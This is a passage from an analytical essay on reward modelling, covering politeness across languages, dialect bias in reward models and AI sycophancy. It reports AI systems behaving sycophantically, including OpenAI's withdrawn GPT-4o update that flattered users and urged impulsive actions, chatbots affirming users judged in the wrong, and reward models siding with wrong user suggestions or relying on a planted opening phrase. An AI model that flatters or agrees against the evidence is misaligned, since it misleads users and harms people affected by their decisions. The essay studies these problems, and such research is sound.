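Asking a friend for a pen scores low on all three, so "Got a pen?" will do, while asking a new boss for a week off scores high on all three.

Critics object that Brown and Levinson's politeness theory generalises from English-speaking cultures. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, questioned it using evidence from Japan, where she thought a person's position in the group mattered more than personal freedom. In one of her examples, the Japanese for "Today is Saturday" can end in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on the listener, even though the sentence imposes nothing on them. Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that speakers make such choices through "discernment", by recognising what the situation requires, whereas Brown and Levinson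 describe deliberate strategies.

Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, replies that Japanese speakers care about face much as others do. On this view, cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how openly people must attend to it. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, agrees with Matsumoto about negative face but notes that speakers' use of honorifics, the forms that mark respect or rank, varies too much to be determined by social rules alone. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to this tension between the universal and the language-specific.

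The dispute is mainly about why people are polite. Both sides accept that the right form depends on who is talking to whom, information that a feature list usually leaves out. Norms also vary within a language. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) cites research showing that "please" is routine in British requests, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other.

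### Formality, warmth and indirectness

People use "polite" for several features that can vary separately:

| Feature | Less of it | More of it |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | "Hi Ken, check the March figures." | "Dear Mr Sato, please review the figures for March." |
| Warmth | "Check the March figures." | "Check the March figures, and thanks for all your hard work!" |
| Indirectness | "Check the March figures." | "Do the March figures look right to you?" |

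Politeness is a judgement about whether a message's mixture of formality, warmth and directness suits the listener and the occasion. "Grab a chair!" is informal and direct but polite in a friend's kitchen. A bank's letter threatening to repossess a house may be formal but not warm. A program could try to measure these qualities from the text alone, but it would also need to know who was reading to judge politeness.

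### Taking the politeness out

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reference letter that claims they managed a team, which they never did. The chatbot could refuse in three ways:

- "I won't write that."
- "I'm sorry, I know this job matters to you, but I won't write that."
- "It might be worth considering other ways to present your experience."

A designer can remove the apology from the second version and leave the refusal intact. The third is harder to edit, because a user could mistake its hint for advice and ask again. If the refusal were direct, that user would learn something new, but a user who had understood the hint would not.

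Whether a reader understands a hint depends partly on culture. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) give the example of someone asking whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American employee might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation by replying "It is possible". An American who read a literal translation could take that for a yes. Rewriting the reply as "No" might preserve the Japanese speaker's meaning, but it would give the American the opposite answer.

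Corrections raise a similar problem. If a user's budget includes the rent twice, "You counted the rent twice" identifies the mistake. Adding "It's an easy slip to make" mostly contributes warmth, which may matter to a beginner who is close to giving up. "You may want to look at the rent again" leaves the user to find the mistake, and some won't. If the direct correction and the hint received equal rewards, training would not favor responses that say what was wrong.

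In Japanese, even a plain request can't avoid marking the relation between speaker and listener, because the verb form does so:

| Request | Rough English equivalent | Typical listener |
|---|---|---|
| *Kakunin shite.* | "Check it." | a close friend or younger sibling |
| *Kakunin shite kudasai.* | "Please check it." | a colleague |
| *Kakunin shite itadakemasu ka.* | "Could I ask you to check it?" | a client or superior |

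All three ask for the same action, so in one sense their content is the same. But removing the polite ending produces a sentence that suits a friend and may offend a client, not a neutral one. Japanese newspapers use plain verb forms without offending anyone because they address no one in particular, but a chatbot is replying to someone.

### What this does to counterfactual pairs

To teach a reward model to ignore politeness, a designer would write a polite and a plain version of the same answer and label them a tie. In English, making the plain version often means deleting "please". In Japanese, the same procedure would teach the model that the first and last requests in the table are equally good for every listener.

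Other parts of the reward could then influence which of the two forms the model uses. In Japanese script, *kakunin shite itadakemasu ka* is seven characters longer than *kakunin shite*. Under the common length penalty of 0.001 per character, using the longer form for ten requests in one answer would lower the reward by 0.07 points. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, training would double the odds of the version suited to friends relative to the polite one, even when the listener is a client.

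Tenzer and colleagues report that language models trained mostly on English lean towards English conventions and often mishandle the language patterns of other cultures. They also cite evidence that a model's output tends to follow the culture of the prompt's language. A designer who uses such a model to translate English pairs into Japanese may therefore get pairs that differ in several ways at once, or that differ less than the originals did. In their own study, Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails into Japanese and found that prompts with cultural guidance could improve the result.

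Checking the pairs with another model may not catch these errors. Korean also marks the relation between speaker and listener in its verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. *LoCar* (2026) reports that language models judging the style of in-car assistants confused the neighbouring polite styles *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Their agreement with human judges on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once a simple program checked the endings. Such a program can confirm which form an answer uses, but someone still has to decide which form it should use with the listener.

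Designers could avoid the worst mistakes by having native speakers write the pairs and by stating in each prompt who is speaking to whom. They could then label two forms as a tie only when both suit that listener.

### American and Japanese emails with AI drafts

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when people receive AI drafts in an unfamiliar style. The analysis included 175 full-time employees, 89 American and 86 Japanese, who each wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language: a request for last-minute leave, a disagreement and a refusal of extra work. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one in a direct, explicit "low-context" style and one in an indirect, apologetic "high-context" style. The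 order of the drafts and the situations varied between participants.

The researchers counted 20 kinds of marker per 100 words. Eight concerned indirectness, such as understatement and rhetorical questions, and twelve softened an imposition, such as apologies, thanks and polite request forms. They combined the two groups into one score because the categories overlapped too much for coders to separate them cleanly. For each marker they also gave a "direct equivalent" without it, and some of these change more than the style:

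| Marker | With the marker | Direct equivalent | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible timing | "Please let me know at your convenience." | "Please respond by end of day Friday." | There is now a deadline |
| Making the favour smaller | Asks for a brief reference letter | Asks for a detailed letter about the sender's achievements | The favour is larger |
| Deference to authority | Leaves the decision to the recipient | Announces a plan that goes ahead unless the recipient objects | The sender decides by default |

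The AI drafts also differed in content. In the disagreement, the low-context draft suggested testing the new method alongside the old one, while the high-context draft only asked the boss to reconsider the timing and procedure. The researchers chose the drafts for their strong contrast in style, which suited their experiment, but a designer couldn't use them as counterfactual pairs because the content changes along with the style.

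Without AI, Japanese participants used more high-context markers than Americans did. With a draft, both groups moved towards its style:

| Change in markers per 100 words | High-context draft | Low-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | +4.90 | −0.53 |
| Japanese participants | +0.23 | −3.70 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts in a culturally unfamiliar style have more influence. A simpler explanation is that people kept most of any draft they got, and an unfamiliar draft was further from their own writing. On average, 87% to 94.5% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. In the study's statistical model, each extra marker in a person's unaided email went with a change 0.93 lower. Someone who started with one more marker therefore finished with only 0.07 more, so little of their own style was left. The true loss may be smaller, because a single email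 about a different situation is a noisy measure of someone's style.

If people edit so little, many will send whatever level of politeness the language model happens to produce, so a reward model that ignores politeness doesn't leave the choice to them.

Participants also said which draft had felt more natural or appropriate:

| Draft preferred | American (89) | Japanese (86) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-context | 27 (30%) | 16 (19%) |
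| High-context | 20 (22%) | 42 (49%) |
| Both equally | 36 (40%) | 20 (23%) |
| Neither | 4 (5%) | 8 (9%) |

Among participants who preferred one draft over the other, 72% of the Japanese and 43% of the Americans chose the high-context draft. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this style would get a bonus of 0.97 points in Japan and a deduction of 0.30 in the United States. Pooling the choices gives a bonus of 0.37, which fits neither group. Strict invariance gives zero, which is clearly wrong for the Japanese participants.

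These figures are only illustrative. The American split of 27 to 20 could easily be due to chance, and each person compared drafts written for different situations. The analysis also left out people who had not generated both drafts, which excluded 50 of 139 Americans but only 3 of 89 Japanese participants. Some of the excluded Americans said they preferred to write in their own words.

### Politeness in conversations with AI

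An email to a boss shows how people want to address someone else, which may differ from how they want a chatbot to address them, and there is less evidence about the latter. Elsweiler and colleagues studied how users address an assistant, analysing 30 chats in which native English speakers cooked with help from an assistant that was secretly a person. Sixteen users wrote as little as possible, often just "next". Seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions, and one was so polite that they apologised to the assistant.

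The researchers then simulated 18,000 conversations, with one language model playing the user and another the assistant. Users in the questioning style received replies up to 90% longer than the tersest users, with up to 38% more pieces of information. These longer replies contained less information for their length. Elsweiler and colleagues see a fairness problem because people with different habits get different amounts of help. However, some terse users may want short replies, and asking questions isn't only a matter of politeness. The simulation can't show which replies real cooks would have preferred.

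In ordinary preference data, counting polite words barely helps predict which answer is preferred. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, a set of chats labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found a correlation of about −0.007 between politeness markers and being the preferred answer, so the markers accounted for roughly 0.005% of the variation in preference.

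Annotators may still care about politeness, since the two answers in many pairs may be about equally polite. A polite marker may also help in one answer and sound insincere in another, and these effects would cancel out. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, which suggests that they measured whole conversations. The two sides of a pair share most of the conversation, so this would push any correlation towards zero. The result still weakens the case for correcting a general bias towards polite words in this dataset, because it shows no sign of one.

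### When a reward model penalises a dialect

Fairness across dialects seems to require reward models to be insensitive to style. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench. They translated both the prompts and the answers into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models became worse at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

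Some of the errors were serious. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number. It reversed that ranking when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", even though the dialect doesn't make disclosing a PIN more acceptable.

The reward models also scored mainstream versions higher than translated versions of the same answers, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Awkward translation may explain part of this gap, since reviewers had rated the naturalness of one set of rules at only 3 out of 5. On text written by people, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. But the tweets had no prompts and bore little resemblance to chatbot answers, so these results are inconclusive too.

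Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models by changing only the dialect of the question. Each question kept the same correct answer, so the target was

r(question in mainstream English, answer) − r(question in African American Language, answer) = 0

For eight of the ten models, the average gap in reward between mainstream English and African American Language differed significantly from zero. The gaps were small, and their direction depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, rewards were higher for mainstream English by 0.43 points on algorithm problems, but higher for African American Language by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. Mathematics showed no significant gap. Weighting the four tasks equally would give an average gap of only 0.06, which could look fair even though users would be treated differently on different tasks. For one base model, further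 training on instructions reversed the bias, changing the gap from +0.41 to −0.19.

### Who is speaking and how the listener is addressed

A reward model can ignore the speaker's dialect, as Yang's condition requires, and still score answers on how they address the listener. It could, for example, prefer *itadakemasu ka* in a message to a client. This is possible because Yang's condition changes the question while keeping the answer fixed, whereas a counterfactual pair for politeness compares two answers to the same question.

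Superficial features are harder to separate from substantive ones when a reward model has to infer from the user's own words how a reply should address them. A Japanese user who writes in formal verb forms gives some evidence of the reply they expect. A reward model trained to ignore every difference in how people write couldn't use that evidence.

A more workable rule would let the user's wording affect how an answer addresses them, but not its facts, its warnings or whether it refuses. Under this rule, the PIN stays private in both dialects. The rule doesn't settle which dialect the chatbot should reply in. In Mire and colleagues' tests, all 17 reward models preferred mainstream English replies to prompts in African American Language. This looks like the same bias, but the researchers also cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot less desirable, including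 on trustworthiness, when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. They conclude that developers should let the dialect's speakers decide.

The rule is harder to apply to indirectness, because a more indirect refusal can leave some users unsure whether they have been refused. A designer then has to decide how much clarity to give up for courtesy.

The rule also doesn't justify inferring someone's preferred style from their nationality. In the email study, 36 of the 86 Japanese participants (42%) either preferred the low-context draft or found both equally natural. Sakai and colleagues warn that automatic adaptation could stereotype people or get their preferences wrong. Letting users choose the style would avoid this, although the researchers note that some users may find the choice a burden.

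## Deference to the user

Users can choose a chatbot's style without changing what it tells them. Many would also like it to agree with them, and researchers usually treat this preference as the source of a fault, sycophancy. Agreeing and deferring are different, though BiasReducer's definition of sycophancy, for example, covers both. "Deference" also has at least four meanings, and a good answer should be deferential in some of these senses.

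### A patient who says no

Suppose a user has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and a doctor has recommended a blood thinner. The user can accurately explain how much the drug would lower their stroke risk and how often it causes serious bleeding, but has decided against it after watching a parent nearly die of a bleed. They ask a chatbot to help write to the doctor.

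The reply could show respect by thanking the user for explaining their reasons, agree with the user's factual claims, which are correct, and accept the user's right to decide by drafting the letter. All three are appropriate here. The reply could also flatter the user by saying that they understand their health better than any doctor does, but that claim has no basis.

A second user refuses the same drug because they wrongly believe aspirin would work just as well. Agreeing would be a mistake, and it would leave the user to decide without realising how much risk they were accepting. A good reply corrects the claim and, if the user still refuses the drug, helps with the letter. It defers to both users about the decision, but only to the first about the facts. A chatbot can also defer about the facts but not the decision, by agreeing with everything the first user says about the drug and then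 refusing to draft the letter.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement each had its own direction in a language model's hidden representation. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without affecting the others, so a designer may be able to remove flattery without suppressing justified agreement.

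Experts also draw distinctions, though not always the same ones. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and shifting to match the user's stance on a personal conflict averaged 1.34. Language that conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. None of the 24 behaviours concerned who makes a decision, so the survey can't show whether experts would call it sycophantic to help the first patient with the letter.

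### What developers owe the user

To call sycophancy a bias, one needs a standard for how often an answer should agree with the user. For factual questions that standard is mostly truth, but not entirely, because a model may be unsure and the user may know better. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 definition that allows for this, under which a model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's position than a rational agent would on the same evidence.

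Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and the user says it is false. If users are right about such claims 80% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

and the model should change its answer. If the user is only guessing, the chance stays at 60% and the same change would be sycophantic. The verdict depends on how reliable the designer takes users to be.

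Because personal advice has no answer key, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other people's judgements in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 language models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

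Strangers on a forum are only one possible standard for how much a chatbot should agree with its user. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human baseline depends on the social role people expect AI to fill. People use chatbots as advisers, neutral outsiders, editors and assistants, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. Suppose strangers would side with a user in 40% of conflicts and close friends in 70%. A chatbot that sides with the user in 55% would be too agreeable for someone who wants a neutral outsider, but too critical for someone who wants a friend.

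Developers also seem to view sycophancy differently. Ye and colleagues interpret the companies' published guidelines as showing that OpenAI treats it mainly as a failure to provide accurate information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in a trusted conversation partner. An answer that gets every fact right but avoids an unwelcome subject might meet the first standard and fail the second.

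### Measuring sycophancy by an opening phrase

A researcher who needs thousands of labelled examples has to pick a feature that a program can add or count. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* defines sycophantic bias as a tendency to agree with the user rather than give reliable or truthful answers. To induce it, the researchers first trained a language model on chats after adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the assistant's messages. They then trained reward models from that model on HH-RLHF, adding the phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, they added it to 30% of preferred and rejected answers alike.

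If the phrase was added to each answer independently, 64% of training pairs had it only in the preferred answer and 4% had it only in the rejected one. When only one answer had the phrase, that answer would therefore be preferred 16 times out of 17. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of log 16, or 2.77 points, which is a strong incentive to rely on the phrase.

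The paper's own method, CausalRM, splits the hidden representation into two parts. It computes the reward from one and trains the other to hold whatever is irrelevant to the reward. The researchers compared it with an ordinary reward model and two earlier methods, and measured how much accuracy each lost relative to training on unaltered data:

| Reward model | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Change (points) | Accuracy on four other datasets | Change (points) |
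|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

If the ordinary model had used only the phrase to judge every test pair in which just one answer contained it, it would have scored about 62% on HH-RLHF. It scored slightly lower, so it had learned to rely on the phrase almost completely. CausalRM had largely learned to ignore the phrase.

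That is a good result for removing a planted phrase, but the phrase captures very little of sycophancy. The researchers added it regardless of what the rest of the answer said, so it could introduce a correction as easily as a capitulation. It is polite at most, and contains no agreement, praise or deference to the user's decision. Wang and colleagues planted the opening "Yes, you are right.", which at least expresses agreement.

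Sycophantic answers often have no telltale phrase. Stanford University (2026) reported that the models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. A reward model that ignored every opening phrase could still give this answer a high score.

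Fein and colleagues came closer to the definition by measuring agreement itself. They took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, added a suggestion from the user, and recorded how often the reward model then sided with the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
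| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%, and a reward model that ignored the suggestion would achieve both, because it could already identify the right answers. Ignoring whether an answer agrees with the user is different, because agreement is correct in the right-hand column and incorrect in the left. A designer who penalised all agreement would improve AllenAI-Llama-8B's first figure at the expense of its second. When Fein and colleagues tried to edit out a direction for user agreement, they could not reduce faulty agreement without losing helpful agreement or accepting other trade-offs. DeBERTa's figures look more like confusion than sycophancy, because it often abandoned a right answer even after a right suggestion.

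How models rank on sycophancy can depend on the measure. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give way when users dispute a fact, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and indirectness in personal advice. Ye and colleagues, who point out this contradiction, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied models openly giving in on checkable claims, while only one studied implicit deference to a user's abilities or status.

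### PRISM-X

Relying on users' own ratings might seem to avoid the need to define which features are superficial, because users can judge for themselves whether an answer is too agreeable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, in conversations about any topic they chose, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

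| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 22.0% | – |
| Llama model given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all participants' preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Both fine-tuned models beat the original, but adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points to the rating and did not significantly change which model participants ranked first at the end. Much of what fine-tuning captured was therefore common to most participants. Kirk and colleagues note that the pooled model may also adapt to people indirectly, through the topics they raise.

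An AI judge scored every model's answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (including claiming shared experiences and acting as a friend) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete, tailored content) by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity.

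Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' average lead of 5 points. Sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points, relationship-seeking for 0.7 and specificity for 2.2. Participants were mostly rewarding other traits, but they did reward sycophancy, and training made the models more sycophantic. The judge's definition combined excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement, so the scores can't show which of these increased.

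The effect also built up within conversations. When a participant became more sycophantic towards the model, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the reverse held too. When GPT-4o played the participants, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who tested only with simulated users could miss the escalation.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

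A year before PRISM-X appeared, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

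The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

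This is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for the size of each effect. It is still unusually direct evidence that people in a short trial can like a model that its developer soon decides to withdraw. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

### Experiments on users

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out whether sycophantic answers do harm. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes the instruction for the sycophantic chatbot, which had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04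 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

In a second experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either sided with them or didn't, in a warm or neutral tone. Replies that sided with them raised their sense of being in the right by about two points. Tone had no significant effect on that judgement or on their willingness to make amends, so training a reward model to ignore warm phrasing would probably do little to prevent this harm.

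Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. In the live chats, nobody also established who had been in the wrong, and a participant who was right may not have been harmed by becoming surer of it. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, because the forum had judged against the person in each story, but participants had less at stake in them.

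In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well other people seemed to understand them. The harm the researchers detected is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it grows.

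In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Short-term preference and paternalism

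These experiments support an argument against taking ratings at face value. People rate an answer within minutes, before it has affected a friendship or a decision. The answer can also distort the rating, because someone who has been convinced by a chatbot that they were right will naturally think it judged the conflict well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Some of the harm also falls on people who never rate the answer, such as the friend who is waiting for an apology.

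Better-informed users might not rate flattering responses much differently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they recognised that it was insincere. If quality means what informed users would choose, some flattery may count as an improvement, and a designer who wants to remove it needs a different standard.

Critics reply that overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment gives them some support. The participants had tried the alternatives, and those who chose the sycophantic chatbot didn't seem to mistake its sympathy for better advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may know exactly what they are asking for. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences and who has the standing to define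 a flourishing life, but leaves both questions open. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the people who set an AI's rules could in principle be coercing users who don't endorse those rules, depending on background conditions. Presumably it matters whether those users can easily switch to another chatbot.

The objection is much stronger for some kinds of deference than for others. Telling the second patient that aspirin protects less well doesn't override the patient, who still decides and now knows the risk. A reward model that favoured refusing to draft the letter would be clearly paternalistic. Withholding unearned praise is a milder case, though it is harder to defend when the user came for reassurance. The objection doesn't cover harm to the friend who gets no apology, because paternalism means overriding people for their own good.

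Designers can also follow what users say they want instead of what they reward in the moment. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users. Many wanted it to "leave the decision to the human", and they often asked it to be impartial or objective. Such preferences can last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. A designer who gives these statements more weight than thumbs-up clicks is still deferring to users, though someone has to decide which to follow when the two conflict.

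Proposed laws can easily confuse the kinds of deference. Ye and colleagues report that a California bill, SB 1119, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Agreeing about aspirin would fit that definition, but so might repeatedly pressing the first patient to take the drug, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

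Another answer to the charge of paternalism is to let users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, as OpenAI proposed after withdrawing its update. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic version. This result supports their doubt only if those participants chose badly, which the critics dispute. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that users select a mode, see brief reasons whenever the model pushes back, and be able to override it. It concedes that defaults and labels would still steer users, and recommends auditing both as well.

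## How a designer's taste becomes an invariance

Users who can select a chatbot's mode at least know that there was a choice to make. A feature list inside a reward model is harder to notice, because researchers report its effects as less bias and higher accuracy. A designer who finds bullet points tiresome or compliments insincere can build that taste into the reward without arguing for it, and the usual tests may then show an improvement. The worry amounts to an argument:

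1. The designer decides which features go on the feature list.
2. Preference data can't show that a feature is on the list by mistake.
3. The benchmark treats the same features as biases.
4. A reward model trained to ignore those features will therefore do well on the benchmark, whether or not they make answers better.
5. So a good benchmark result is not evidence that the list was right.

The argument doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. It also doesn't show that any particular list is wrong, because the benchmark result would look the same if every entry were correct. Its strength depends on its first three steps, each of which holds only in part.

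### Where the entries come from

Designers usually have some basis for the features they list as superficial. Liu and colleagues, for example, based BiasReducer's list on earlier studies showing that features such as length and confidence influence scores. Whether that influence is a mistake is a separate question that often depends on a definition.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had preference models compare answers that contained a feature, such as bold type or a list, with the same answers after the feature was removed. They call a model unbiased if it picks each version about half the time. They also call human evaluators biased, partly because 39% of the answers that Chatbot Arena visitors preferred had lists, compared with 32% of those they rejected. Under this definition, a human preference for lists counts as bias however many people share it, so it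 could never be evidence against treating lists as superficial.

A small amount of data can also give a reward model a preference about format. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every example containing a list, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the version with a list was always preferred, the figure rose to 77.5%. They meant this as a warning about contaminated data, but a designer could use a few hundred pairs in the same way to train a reward model to score lists lower.

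Different teams have listed opposite features as superficial. Zhou and colleagues, who built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, include "concreteness bias", a preference for specific details such as numbers and technical terms. Another team, discussed below, includes a preference for vagueness. A reward model could satisfy both teams by ignoring how specific an answer is. But each team trains its models on examples in which the losing answer has the listed feature, so one method pushes models away from specific answers and the other pushes them away from vague ones.

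### How the benchmarks pick a winner

JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, seven of which concern the style of an answer. Zhou and colleagues define bias as a change in the verdict caused by "task-irrelevant" attributes, so someone must already have decided which attributes are irrelevant. They start with pairs of answers that people have compared. To test for a style bias, they use a language model to remove the feature from the preferred answer and add it to the rejected one. They keep the original label and measure how often a judge that was right about the original pair is wrong about the rewritten pair.

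Annotators don't judge the rewritten pairs, which keep their original labels. If annotators had preferred an answer because its headings made it easier to follow, the label would remain after the rewrite had removed the reason for it. To guard against this, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge the rewritten pairs, and kept only those where its judgment matched the original label. This is a sensible check on the label, but it also removes the cases in which a feature improved an answer. The researchers built training data in a similar way, and discarded a pair in which the user had written "I want to argue with you" because adding headings and structure had turned the weaker reply into a useful guide to debating.

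Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the original order still held in 97% of them. Their instructions required them to assume that the added feature "is never a reason to prefer a response". Their agreement therefore shows that the rewrites rarely damaged the rest of the answer, but not that the feature was irrelevant.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind BiasReducer, relies mainly on correctness. It has about 1,300 prompts. For programming, the right answer passes a set of tests, and for mathematics it matches the known solution. For general questions, a language model inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For safety, which makes up a third of the prompts, the right answer is to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones that sound alarming, so that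 part depends on a policy about refusals as well as on facts.

Each right and wrong answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The "hard" score covers comparisons where the right answer has the plainer style, the "easy" score covers the reverse, and the "normal" score covers pairs in the same style. In 2024, the top-ranked reward model scored 89.0% on easy and 46.6% on hard. The gap is strong evidence of a fault, since length and formatting often outweighed correctness.

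A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on easy and hard comparisons, while one that penalized style would score higher on the hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B, a language model that the researchers tested as a reward model, scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones, the best hard score among their top 20. A designer who looked only at the hard score would have mistaken this penalty on length and formatting for robustness. Liu and colleagues report only the hard score for BiasReducer.

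The three tests they used decide the winner in different ways, but all of them put the suspect feature on the losing side:

| Test | What decides the winner | Where the feature is |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBiasBench, style biases | people's choice before the rewrite | added to the loser, removed from the winner |
| RM-Bench, hard part | facts, program tests, known solutions and refusal rules | the loser is longer or more formatted |
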